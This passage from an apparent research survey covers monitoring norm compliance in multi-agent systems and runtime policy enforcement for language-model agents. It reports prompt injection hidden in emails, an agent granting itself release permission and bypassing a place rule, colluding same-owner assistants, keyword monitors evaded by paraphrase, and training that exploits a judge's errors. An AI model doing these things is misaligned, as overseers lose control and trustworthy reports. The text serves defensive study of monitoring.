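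However, a monitor doesn't always need to observe everything. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018), a monitor can infer that an action didn't happen if its sensors capture every instance of that action. It can then report a violation if it has established that an obligation applied and has expired, and its sensors never recorded the required action. The community could record every medicine delivery by having volunteers leave the medicines in a locker that logs each deposit. A missing deposit would then be evidence of a missed delivery, provided that nobody could fulfil the norm another way.

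Sensors cost money, so Criado also studies which ones to buy. In her smart-home example, two norms forbid residents to raise or lower the thermostat, and a third forbids opening a window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1 unit and a sensor package for the air conditioning costs 5, so a budget of 5 covers either but not both. The window sensor cannot establish a violation of any of the three norms, because it detects only that a window is open, not whether the air conditioning is on. The package fully covers both thermostat norms. In a short run with two violations, the package detects one and the window sensor detects neither.

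### Full and approximate reconstruction

Criado and Such offer two ways to reconstruct unobserved actions. Full reconstruction considers combinations of moves by all the unseen agents. In the robot example, r2 has two possible moves and r3 has three, which makes six pairs. Seeing r3 in *a* rules out four of them. The method then accepts only the move that the remaining two pairs share, r3's move from *e* to *a*.

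With *n* unseen agents and *k* possible actions each, there are *kⁿ* combinations. Twenty unseen robots with three moves each would have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The bound printed in the paper swaps the base and exponent, apparently by mistake. It would give only 20³ = 8,000 combinations for the same robots, and it would not explain why adding agents makes full reconstruction impractical.

Approximate reconstruction lists each agent's possible actions separately. Whenever only one action remains for an agent, the monitor records that action as known and checks the other agents again. For the twenty robots, this takes at most 20 passes over 60 possible moves, or 1,200 checks.

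The saving can reduce precision, because the approximate method ignores restrictions on which actions can happen together. Suppose Ana was either shopping or helping to lift a wheelchair. Lifting it takes two people, and nobody else could have been lifting, so full reconstruction would show that she was shopping. The approximate method would leave both possibilities open.

Only the approximate method, as Criado and Such define it, reports discovered violations such as r2's. Full reconstruction could report this violation by the same reasoning, since r2 breaks the norm in both remaining pairs, but their version stops at identifying actions.

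### How much reconstruction helped in simulations

Criado and Such tested the methods in 2015 on simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The robots moved at random, and the researchers varied the share of corridors with cameras. The table gives the percentage of all violations that each monitor detected.

| Corridors watched | Ordinary monitor | Approximate method: identified | Approximate method: discovered |
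|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

When cameras covered 40% of corridors, inference raised the total from 31% to 52%. Inference found nothing when there were no cameras, because there were no observations to base it on.

Full reconstruction was practical only in small buildings, with at most ten offices and five robots. With 40% of corridors watched, it found 68% of violations, compared with 32% for the ordinary monitor. The approximate method did about as well, identifying 67% and discovering another 5%. These buildings suited the approximate method because there was only one norm and no robot's actions depended on another's.

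Full reconstruction had a clear advantage in further small simulations with randomly generated norms and actions that could depend on each other. When the monitor had a 40% chance of observing each action, full reconstruction found 56% of violations, the approximate method 45% and the ordinary monitor 32%. These simulations gave the monitor extra information by assuming that it could always detect when an agent was idle.

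Inference helped most when agents had few options. In large buildings with about one corridor per office, the approximate method found 98% of violations and the ordinary monitor found 51%. When corridors linked every pair of offices, the figures were 56% and 42%. Inference would probably help less in the mutual-aid community, because a person or a language-model assistant can do far more things at any moment than a robot choosing a corridor. Elimination might still work for narrow choices inside the app, such as accepting, declining or withdrawing a request.

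The detection rates also depend on the robots acting at random. They would not carry over to robots that deliberately broke the norm where there were no cameras, although the deductions about r2 and r3 would still be valid.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Criado and Such assume that each action has a fixed, known effect and that the monitor knows what every agent can do. Criado's later monitor allows for idle agents, so it does not need the assumption behind the verdict on r2. It still requires predictable actions, accurate sensors and full knowledge of the starting state.

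*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) presents a monitor that accepts uncertainty about both what happened and when. The monitor uses assumptions about how the system works, which can allow it to assess events it cannot observe and reach verdicts earlier. Suppose a volunteer must deliver a prescription by 9 p.m., and the only pharmacy that holds it closes at 6 p.m. If nobody has collected the prescription by then, the monitor can report a violation three hours before the deadline. If the assumption about the pharmacy is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too.

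A monitor can also assign probabilities to what an unobserved event might have been. In *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) use the example of a Mars rover that is due to receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving itself, 90% of messages are routine signals that change nothing, 5% are orders to drive at maximum speed, 3% to stop and 2% to drive at low speed. If a message goes missing, the rover assigns these probabilities to the four possibilities and updates them as more messages arrive. It can also query nearby rovers about what they received.

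The same approach could estimate whether Ana delivered the shopping when the confirmation is missing. If 95% of the community's deliveries arrive on time, hers probably did too. But that estimate reflects other members' behaviour more than Ana's, and a newcomer with an unfamiliar assistant may have no relevant history. Probabilities are therefore a reasonable way to decide which deliveries to ask about, but a poor basis for penalising someone.

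For language-model agents, even a list of possible actions may be unavailable. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, instead specifies which records can settle each question, and uses the same three verdicts as Bulling and colleagues. A missing entry counts as evidence that something didn't happen only if the log is known to be complete. Han proves that removing genuine records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it. The proof doesn't cover falsified records.

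In Han's experiments, groups of agents had to choose an answer from several reports, under a rule that two copies of the same story count once. In one run, the admission step, which decides which reports count, wrongly included both copies, but the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and still answered correctly. The violation was visible only in the log of the admission step. The final answer was correct in 43 of 72 cases where Han had deliberately broken the admission rule.

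Across the four kinds of rule that Han tested, a language model identified the broken rule in 26% of cases from public outputs and 63% from internal records. With a generic prompt, it often claimed more certainty than the records justified. Prompts that stated what counted as evidence largely prevented this, but the improvement did not fully transfer to other systems. When irrelevant records were removed, the model's conclusion stayed the same in all 287 valid comparisons on Han's own test cases, but in only 13 of 28 on a workflow that other developers had built. The mutual-aid community would therefore need to test such a checker on its own records, including some with entries deliberately removed.

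## Who monitors, and why they would report truthfully

Someone still has to run the checking program and report events that are missing from the record. In the mutual-aid community, this could be whoever runs the app, the two members involved in an exchange, or uninvolved members.

| Monitor | Cost | Coverage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The operator pays for every check | Everything inside the app, nothing outside it | A high compliance rate is good publicity |
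| Parties to the exchange | Very low, since they are already there | Their own exchange, including the doorstep | Each may gain from a verdict against the other |
| Uninvolved members | Time and effort for each check | Whatever the app shows them | Little reason to check, and perhaps a friend to protect |

Monitoring often takes the least effort when the parties do it themselves. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, studied long-lived communities that share water, forests or pasture. Where farmers take turns to irrigate, the next farmer waits nearby for the current one to finish, so each keeps the other from cheating without extra effort. The delivery norm works similarly, because a neighbour waiting for medicine will notice if it is late. But someone whose diagnosis appears in a message between two other members may never find out, so the platform or uninvolved members need to check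 compliance with the norm on health details.

### Paying members to check

As an invented example, suppose 100 members' assistants post messages to a shared board, and one message in ten reveals somebody's health details. Each message is worth 1 unit to the member whose assistant posts it. Checking a message takes 0.3 units of effort, and each leak does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over the members.

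Suppose a check prevents 1 unit of harm on average. Subtracting 0.3 for the checker's effort and 0.1 for discarded messages leaves the community with a net gain of 0.6. The checker's own share of the prevented harm is only 0.01, so every member does better by leaving the work to others. Fines could pay for checking, but in an open system an offender can avoid them by leaving and rejoining under another name.

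Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, pay monitors in tokens that members need in order to post. They had outlined the idea two years earlier in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016). If *b* is the probability that a message breaks the norm by accident, each round works as follows:

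1. A randomly chosen member submits a message and pays one token to another random member.
2. Members who want to earn tokens volunteer to check it, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the message complies, it is posted and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If it breaks the norm, the system discards it. A random member who has enough tokens pays the monitor 1/*b* tokens.

With *b* = 0.1, the reward is ten tokens, so a monitor earns an average of one token per check, which equals the price of posting. Monitors must show evidence that anyone can verify quickly, so they earn nothing for a false accusation. They also earn nothing for ignoring a violation.

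Members pass tokens to each other because a central reserve would let the number of tokens they hold drift. After a lucky run of discoveries, members would have so many tokens that nobody would volunteer. Many would have too few to post after an unlucky run.

### When a member gains by checking

A token's only value is the message it buys. Suppose each member posts once a week and values a message next week at 90% of one today. For a member with no tokens, a reward of ten tokens is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.86. A check has a one in ten chance of earning that reward, so it is worth 0.59 and costs 0.3. A member who already has *h* tokens will spend those first, which reduces the value of a check to 0.59 × 0.9*ʰ*.

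| Tokens held | Expected value of a check | Gain after the cost of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.28 | −0.02 |

This member should volunteer when holding six tokens or fewer. The calculation leaves out tokens that pass between random members and the chance to earn more later. In the full model, the cut-off also depends on how many members are competing to volunteer. A sole volunteer could safely wait until one token was left, but a member with many rivals should start sooner.

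Alechina and colleagues prove that if the community is large enough and its members are patient enough, there is a cut-off *k* that forms an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by abandoning it while everyone else uses it. In this equilibrium, every message is checked, so no accidental violation is posted. However, there is another equilibrium in which nobody ever checks, so the operator would need to announce the intended one and ask members to follow it.

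In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theory's prediction. With 100 agents, the deviations were about ten times larger. The researchers thought deviations of this size might still be tolerable. All the simulated agents followed the recommended strategy, so the simulations did not test whether real members would.

### Deliberate violations

When members gain by breaking the norm, no equilibrium can prevent every violation. If monitors caught every attempt, nobody would make one. Monitors would then earn nothing and stop checking, so members would again gain by breaking the norm.

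The operator can instead choose a tolerable rate of attempted violations, β\*, and pay 1/β\* tokens for each discovery. Suppose a compliant message is worth 1 to its sender and a message that breaks the norm is worth κ = 2, perhaps because mentioning an illness brings help faster. The system checks a proportion 1 − 1/κ of messages, which is half, and decides whether to check each one only after it is submitted. A violation then brings 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as a compliant message.

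Senders are now indifferent between complying and violating, so the system adjusts the checks to keep violations near the target. If the observed rate is β, it checks a proportion 1 − β\*/(βκ) of messages. With a target of 2% and an observed rate of 4%, it would check 75% of messages, and senders would do better to comply. At the target rate, half of the attempted violations go unchecked, so 1% of all messages violate the norm and are still posted.

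The scheme needs some members to keep attempting violations so that monitors have something to find, which is awkward for a community that has declared privacy as a value. It also covers only norms that forbid a single action, so it does not cover the 48-hour delivery norm.

### When a violation is a matter of judgement

Members may disagree about whether "can't have sugar" reveals a health condition. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a randomly chosen committee vote on such cases. No one can verify the verdict independently, so payments depend on whether a member agrees with the majority, an approach called peer prediction. A member who votes against the majority pays the sender one token. If the majority finds a violation, each member who voted with it receives slightly less than (1 − *b*)/*b* tokens from the sender.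 If the majority clears the message, those who voted with it receive nothing.

With *b* = 0.1, the reward is just under nine tokens. If the rest of the committee votes honestly and makes no mistakes, the average results are:

- **Always voting "violation" without reading:** a small loss, because the member wins just under nine tokens one time in ten and loses one token the other nine times.
- **Always voting "acceptable" without reading:** a loss of 0.1 tokens.
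- **Reading the message and voting honestly:** a gain of about 0.9 tokens.

Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting "acceptable" every time. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the norm upheld. That expectation is reasonable for Wikipedia, one of their examples, but the payments alone do not ensure honest voting.

Committees also add work, because several members must judge each message. If each member misjudges one message in ten, a committee of ten will wrongly clear well under 0.05% of violations. Starting with five members, and adding five more only if fewer than four agree, keeps the rate at roughly 0.05% and reduces the average committee to about five and a half members.

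### How people monitor one another

Self-governed communities have rewarded monitoring in other ways. In Ostrom's cases, Spanish irrigation guards kept part of the fines, and the farmers could dismiss a guard who neglected the job. Members who monitored gained status and learned how many others were keeping the rules, which mattered to people who would comply only if most others did.

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show how often self-monitoring fails. Their members also expected to live beside each other for generations, unlike the users of an app. Still, Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010) describes a broader study of 178 groups of forest users, which found a strong correlation between monitoring and forest density. *Community-based monitoring to facilitate water management by local institutions in Costa Rica* (Bernedo Del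 Carpio, Alpizar and Ferraro, 2021) reports a randomised trial which suggests that outsiders can usefully encourage such monitoring, although the result needs replication.

Strangers rarely confront someone who breaks a norm. *Norm enforcement in the city revisited* (Berger and Hevenstone, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers dropped litter in front of commuters in Bern, Zurich and New York. *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern* (Fradera, 2016) reports that people challenged the litterer directly in 10% of cases in Switzerland and 4% in New York. Quiet disapproval, such as muttering or head-shaking, was more common. When the researchers varied the surroundings, people directly challenged the litterer in nearly 8% of incidents where the area was clean, but in fewer than 3% where rubbish bags already lay around the bin.

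NYU Abu Dhabi's *Littering Experiment Challenges Popular Theory on Bystander Intervention* describes field experiments at train stations in Cologne in which most people were unwilling to punish a worse offence more severely, mainly because they feared retaliation. If members of the mutual-aid community behave similarly, complaints could become rarer as violations become more common. A fall in complaints would then be poor evidence of better behaviour, and random checks would be a useful comparison. A confidential way to report might also help.

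People may also keep quiet out of sympathy. During the depression of the 1930s, villagers in Yamanaka, Japan, took wood illegally from the commons. Inspectors who saw them said nothing because they thought the villagers were desperate and the problem would pass.

### How monitoring affects the people monitored

Monitoring can weaken people's willingness to cooperate. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) reports experiments in rural Colombia in which villagers decided how much to take from a shared forest. Participants in five villages could talk to each other, while those in five others faced an imposed limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding it. Villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk, and their choices became more self-interested.

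The experiment combined an outside rule with weak inspection, so it does not isolate the effect of being watched. Talking may also explain part of the difference. Other results suggest that it matters who chooses the arrangement. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, groups that discussed and adopted their own system of sanctions achieved 90% of the best possible return. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) found that voluntary information sharing could restrain people's use of a shared resource more than mandatory sharing did. These results favor letting members help design the checks before the community introduces them.

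Monitoring also raises a privacy problem, because a human monitor who finds a diagnosis in a message learns it. The token scheme can run without a central bank if every member tracks everyone's balance, but this could reveal who often asks for help. If a local check screened each assistant's outgoing messages, a human monitor would need to see only the doubtful sentence, without names.

A message may be about a neighbour who never agreed to such checks. The community would then need that neighbour's consent as well as the sender's, or a rule that keeps these messages away from human monitors.

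People also need a way to contest a finding. Ostrom's example is a rule that each irrigator must send one individual for a day to help clean the canals, which leaves open whether a ten-year-old counts as an individual or four hours as a day. Long-lived communities had quick and cheap ways to settle such disputes. Ostrom argues that without them, people who make honest mistakes may come to see the rules as unfair and stop complying. In the committee scheme, the majority's verdict is final, and the members who found the violation have earned tokens from it. An appeal should therefore go to people who earned nothing from the verdict, and the accused member should see the evidence first.

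### Assistants that share a model or an owner

Software lets monitors check using fewer resources. If a check uses 0.01 units instead of 0.3, it benefits the community whenever a leak does more than 1.1 units of harm, rather than only when it does more than 4. The owner decides whether an assistant volunteers, so the tokens would still have to motivate the owner.

Accuracy is a bigger problem, because the calculation for committees assumes that members make mistakes independently. Ten independent members who are each wrong 10% of the time will wrongly clear about 0.015% of violations. But ten assistants running the same model may all misread the same message. If they always erred together, the committee would clear 10% of violations, no better than a single assistant. If only half of each assistant's errors were shared by all ten, the rate would still be at least 5%, more than 300 times the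 rate for independent members.

Peer prediction would then reward the shared mistake, because an assistant that alone recognised the violation would be penalised for disagreeing. The scheme with a single monitor has a similar weakness. An assistant may write "can't have sugar" because its model does not treat the phrase as a health detail, and a monitor running the same model is likely to make the same mistake. The community could measure the problem by planting messages with invented health details and counting how often different assistants miss the same ones.

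Assistants with the same owner pose a different risk, because they could deliberately approve each other's messages. Random selection gives small coalitions little chance to do this. If ten of 500 volunteers are colluding, the chance that two or more of them join a committee of ten is below 1.5%. But if one company controls 300 of 1,000 assistants, the formula in Alechina and colleagues' 2018 paper gives a chance of about 30% that a single monitor checking one of their messages also belongs to the company. If three monitors must agree that a message complies, the chance that all three belong to the company falls to 2.6%, and with four it falls to 0.8%.

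The token scheme gives new members no tokens, so nobody can escape a debt by rejoining under another name and posting immediately. But new members can still volunteer as monitors, and one owner can easily enrol many assistants. The community should therefore select monitors by owner, excluding whoever controls the assistant under review. Where possible, it should choose owners whose assistants run different models.

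## Checking language-model agents against written policies

A checker needs only two time stamps to check the delivery norm, but the rules for language-model agents usually come in a policy written in ordinary language. The agents' records contain messages and tool calls (requests for other software to do something, such as search a database or send an email), and the checker has to work out how each rule applies to them. For example, the rule "Do not pass on members' health details" doesn't mention a tool, and the tool that sends messages works the same way whatever they contain, so the checker can't tell from the choice of tool alone whether an agent broke the rule.

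Checking one action at a time also misses violations that build up over several. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent that arranges medical evacuations. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo manifest's free text, and the aircraft crosses. Each step would be acceptable on its own, but together they misuse the marking.

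An agent can also violate a policy by leaving out a step. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed three customer-service policies. Procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation, made up 67% of the airline policy and nearly all of the retail and telecom policies. Requirements to take steps in a fixed order made up 54% of the telecom policy but less than 5% of the other two. A telecom agent that skips a diagnostic step while advising a customer may never change the account, so a check that runs only on account changes would miss the omission.

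### Compiling a clause into rules

One way to connect a policy with a record is to translate the policy into formal rules and apply them before each action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called FORGE that does this. State-machine monitors follow the order of events, whereas FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with arrows to the later events that may depend on it. When an agent is about to act, FORGE pauses the action, collects the relevant facts and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. It then allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent why.

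The community's norm on health details needs an exception before anyone compiles it. As it stands, Marta's assistant may not mention her diabetes to the volunteer who does her shopping, even if she wants it to. Suppose the community lets members name people who may know (this and the rest of the example are invented). The clause now reads: "An assistant must not send a member's health details to anyone whom that member has not named." In Datalog, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", it becomes three rules:

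```
Carries(e, m) :- ReadsHealthField(e, m).
Carries(e, m) :- DependsOn(e, d), Carries(d, m).
Deny(a) :- Message(a, recipient), Carries(a, m),
           not Named(m, recipient).
```

Under the first rule, an event carries member *m*'s health details if it reads the health field in that member's profile. Under the second, an event also carries the details if it depends on another event that carries them. Because the second rule applies to its own results, it covers chains of dependent events of any length, through any number of assistants. The third rule blocks any message that carries the details to someone *m* has not named.

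In the following record, Marta has named Jordi and nobody else.

| Event | What happens | Depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta's assistant reads the health field in her profile | – | Not a message |
| 2 | It asks Jordi's assistant to leave sugar off the shopping list because of her diabetes | 1 | Allowed |
| 3 | Jordi's assistant asks the whole group where to find biscuits that Marta can eat | 1, 2 | Blocked |
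| 4 | Jordi's assistant tells the group that he will be late on Saturday | 1, 2 | Blocked |

Event 3 doesn't mention diabetes, so a filter for diagnoses would let it through. The rules block it because it depends on event 2, which depends on event 1. A monitor that watched only Jordi's assistant could not trace where the information came from.

Event 4 is a mistake. FORGE treats a language model's output as depending on every message in the history it was given, because nobody can tell which messages the model used. Once Jordi's assistant has read the note about Marta, the rules block everything it sends to the group while the note stays in its history.

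Experiments show that such caution can greatly reduce the useful work an agent does. AgentDojo is a test suite in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, such as emails. With a simple defence that repeats the user's request, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. When Palumbo and colleagues added a strict policy that forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text, attack success fell to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. With a finer policy, which checks what the user asked for and where an action's target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. For most communities the finer policy would be the better choice, though the agent still completes about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than with the simple defence alone.

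Where the rules fit the task closely, enforcement can have little effect on task success. In a system of five agents that research drug side effects, agents had to obtain a supervisor's approval before requesting official drug-label data. They made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. With FORGE, they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, because a blocked agent could ask for approval and try again.

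### Labels that follow the data

Agents that run commands on a computer are also hard to check, because a command's text may not reveal what it will do. A one-line command can start a script that reads and uploads dozens of files. The engine in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system. It monitors the command's requests to the operating system, infers simple actions from them, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and applies the policy to those actions. If the policy allows them all, the engine makes the command's changes permanent, and otherwise it discards them. It holds back network requests until it has checked them.

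Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy has changed the report's label. Copying a file this way doesn't restrict the agent's other work, since the contents never enter the model's working memory. Per-file labels would not help Jordi's assistant in this way, because it has read the note.

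Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents, some of which included an attack. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, both rates fell, to 89.2% of attacks and 3.5% of harmless runs. It applied a list of permitted network addresses inconsistently, whereas a formal rule applies such a list the same way every time.

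The perfect score somewhat overstates Tether's performance. The researchers left out runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether does not yet model, and they refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks. They also report that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other need someone or something to read the content, for instance because the agent put malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit.

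### Place, timing and meaning

Kekatos and colleagues divide a clause into parts that different monitors can check. One part concerns where something may go, another what must have happened beforehand, and another what a text means. The health clause divides naturally in this way:

- **Place:** the message may reach only people whom the member has named.
- **Timing:** the member must have named them before the assistant sends it.
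- **Meaning:** the text reveals something about the member's health.

The monitor for place checks where information could go as well as where it is. If an assistant linked Marta's private chat to a weekly group digest, this monitor would block the link before any message passed through it.

The monitor for meaning gives less certain results than the others, so the framework has four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. RV-LTL uses the same four, but its "presumably" means that later events could change the verdict, while in this framework it means that the verdict rests on a fallible reading of a text. An operator can decide whether a presumed violation should block the action or be sent to a person.

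Each monitor alone let seven of nine designed attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped every attack if presumed violations were also blocked, and all but one if they weren't. Because nine attacks are few, the researchers also generated 400 varied scenarios in each of two settings, and the full combination made no errors. But they designed the attacks and scenarios around their own rules, and their monitor for meaning uses a fixed list of words. Someone who wrote "can't have sugar" would get past it unless that phrase was on the list.

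### What the guarantees assume

FORGE guarantees that no action breaks the compiled policy, provided that it receives accurate facts and intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect. Kekatos and colleagues found violations of both conditions when they attacked their own system.

The researchers' rule about where medical records could go covered some of the tools that could move a record, but the tools for creating, copying and summarising a record bypassed the check. An agent could therefore put a record somewhere forbidden without breaking any rule the monitor applied. The agent also had access to the tool that granted permission to release records, so it gave itself permission. The researchers fixed the first problem by checking every tool that can place a record, and the second by recording who granted each permission and ignoring any granted by the agent.

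The mutual-aid community could make the same mistakes. An assistant might mention Marta's diabetes in a shared calendar entry, which the rule about messages does not cover. If assistants can edit the list of people a member has named, Jordi's assistant could add the whole group. The app should accept a name only when Marta enters it herself.

Tether offers stronger assurance about the policy itself. Its researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that their 24 rules have seven properties, such as never letting secret data leave the local network. The proofs hold for action sequences of any length. They do not cover the step that infers actions from a command's behaviour, so the researchers tested that step with generated workflows and an attacking agent. The attacks exposed gaps, and their success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

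No proof can show that the rules match the intended meaning of the written policy. Like genRTEC, FORGE can use a language model to draft the rules, and the draft may likewise misstate the policy. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has at least one rule (coverage) and that every rule has a basis in the text (faithfulness). For the health clause, if the policy mentions calendar entries, a coverage check should detect a missing rule for them. If the policy mentions only messages, rules that cover only messages would be faithful, and the gap would be in the policy.

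### Clauses that resist compilation

A clause compiles well if its terms match things the system already records, such as recipients, permissions and amounts. The following invented clauses from the community's policy show where compiling becomes difficult.

| Clause | Can rules check it? |
|---|---|
| Ask your owner before accepting a request | Yes, if the app logs the owner's answer |
| Send health details only to people the member has named | Partly: rules can trace details from a labelled field, but not recognise them in free text |
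| Tell members about the appeal process when they dispute a finding | Partly: a rule needs something to recognise a dispute and an adequate explanation |
| Don't pressure someone who has declined to help | Hardly: it depends on tone and context |

The second clause fails if Marta types "I'm diabetic" in a chat or if her assistant infers the condition from her shopping, because in either case the rules have no labeled health detail to trace.

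One solution is to let a rule consult a language model. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with a four-agent personal assistant that served its owner, Alex, and the people around him. When the manager's agent asked the private agent when Alex was free, the first reply mentioned medical appointments, a family dinner and stress over a failed pitch. A rule had a language model judge whether the reply gave reasons for Alex's absence, and FORGE blocked the reply. The private agent then rewrote it without access to the original information, giving only the free and busy times. Although the rule was formal, its verdict depended on the language model's judgment. Palumbo and colleagues note that a single missed phrase would be a privacy breach, and that nobody has established the error rate when someone tries to deceive the model.

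Omissions need a different method, because there is no forbidden action to trigger a rule. Kang and colleagues turned each policy into a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a separate language model identifies the step each open request has reached and lists what is missing for the agent. On telecom tasks, the share that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. The gains were much smaller on airline and retail tasks, whose policies contain few ordered steps. The agent can still ignore the advice, so this method does not strictly enforce the policy.

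### Judge models

A judge model skips most of the translation because it takes both the clause and the record as text. It reports whether the record breaks the clause, often with a score and an explanation. It can therefore try to check clauses about tone or hints, and anyone who can write a clause can use it.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the principles that AI developers publish for their own systems. A language model wrote test prompts for individual statements of principle, the models answered, and judge models marked whether each answer adhered to the statement. The headline score for each developer's flagship model is an average over three judges. As with committees of assistants, averaging does not correct a misreading that all three share. The prompts were also written for the test, so the results give little evidence of how an assistant behaves after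 weeks of use by the community's members.

Judging real records takes a lot of work because they are long and must be judged again for every new clause. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a less laborious procedure on 900 records of agents at work. One model, the writer, reads each record once and writes a factual account of what the agent did, called a ledger. The writer has not seen any policy and may not pass judgement. Another model, the reader, then uses only the ledger to check whether the agent followed each new policy.

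Checking one record against eight policies took 45,000–50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with a ledger, compared with 240,000 when rereading the record for each policy. The ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading for a single policy, but fewer in total for two or more.

The ledger was often more accurate too. The researchers measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a violating record gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across eight sets of policies, a model reading the ledger did at least as well as the same model rereading the full records, and clearly better on four. On policies that combine several facts, such as "don't email anyone the user didn't mention", reading the ledger scored 0.777 and rereading scored 0.706. Rereading with a model more than twice as large scored only 0.713. A plausible reason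 is that the few relevant facts are hard to find in long records.

The reader's verdicts also depended on the policy's terms. The researchers tested this with small edits that reversed the correct verdict, such as raising a spending limit to just above the amount spent. A judge that reacted only to how suspicious the records seemed would have failed this test. With ledgers, the reader judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs, compared with 60% when it reread the records.

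Ledgers did worse whenever the writer left out something that a later policy needed:

- **Long outputs:** on records of agents using a computer, where the evidence was often in file contents, ledgers scored 0.770 and rereading scored 0.896.
- **Who acted:** when customers could also use tools, ledgers often failed to say whether the customer or the agent had taken a step, which caused false accusations.
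- **What a message said:** on two policies that depended on the content of messages, one of them a ban on passing on private information, ledgers scored 0.127 lower than rereading.

The health clause is the type of clause affected by the last failure. The community could use ledgers to check whether assistants accepted requests without asking, but it should judge health details from the messages themselves. It would have to keep those messages for a while, which creates its own privacy risk. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. They advise organisations to keep the original records and have a person read them before any serious decision.

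### Provoking violations with simulated users

A judge can assess only what is in the record. If no member has asked an assistant about a neighbour's health, the record cannot show how the assistant would respond. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) train a language model to find out by talking to a deployed agent as a customer would. They call this model an auditor, although they intend it for the agent's own operator to use.

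The main target was a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 policies, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The tester saw only the agent's replies. During training, a set of checkers examined the full record, including hidden tool calls, and rewarded the tester for the violations it caused. The first violation of a policy in a conversation earned full credit, the second earned half and further ones earned nothing, so the tester earned more by finding new kinds of failure. It lost credit for messages that no customer would plausibly write.

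In one conversation the tester asked for a flight without giving a departure city. The agent politely asked for it, but had also called the search tool without that required information, an error that someone reading only the replies would have missed.

Across 50 conversations, the best of the trained testers exposed violations of 12 of the 20 policies, or 60%. A larger model without the training exposed violations of 35%, and randomly chosen customer scenarios exposed violations of 5%. Training helped less on a separate customer-service benchmark, where it raised the number of policies with exposed violations from two to three out of ten.

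The policies that the tester never triggered may not be safe. More than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, and it rarely made or changed a booking, so the tester seldom reached situations where the booking rules apply. A simulated customer who cooperated and completed bookings exposed 60% of the policies under stricter scoring, slightly more than the trained testers' 55%. A community could therefore start with ordinary simulated members who see their requests through, and add adversarial ones later.

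The stricter scoring was necessary because the judge model was unreliable. Sixteen policies had exact checks, but the judge helped to assess the other four. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of its cases by hand. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge's labels matched theirs in only 39.6% of cases. Its reports that the agent had failed to suggest a more expensive option were right 65% of the time, while its reports of a missing confirmation were always wrong. One training method exploited this error, and the number of reported missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 during training, although an exact check confirmed none of them.

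### Correcting a violation rate for the judge's errors

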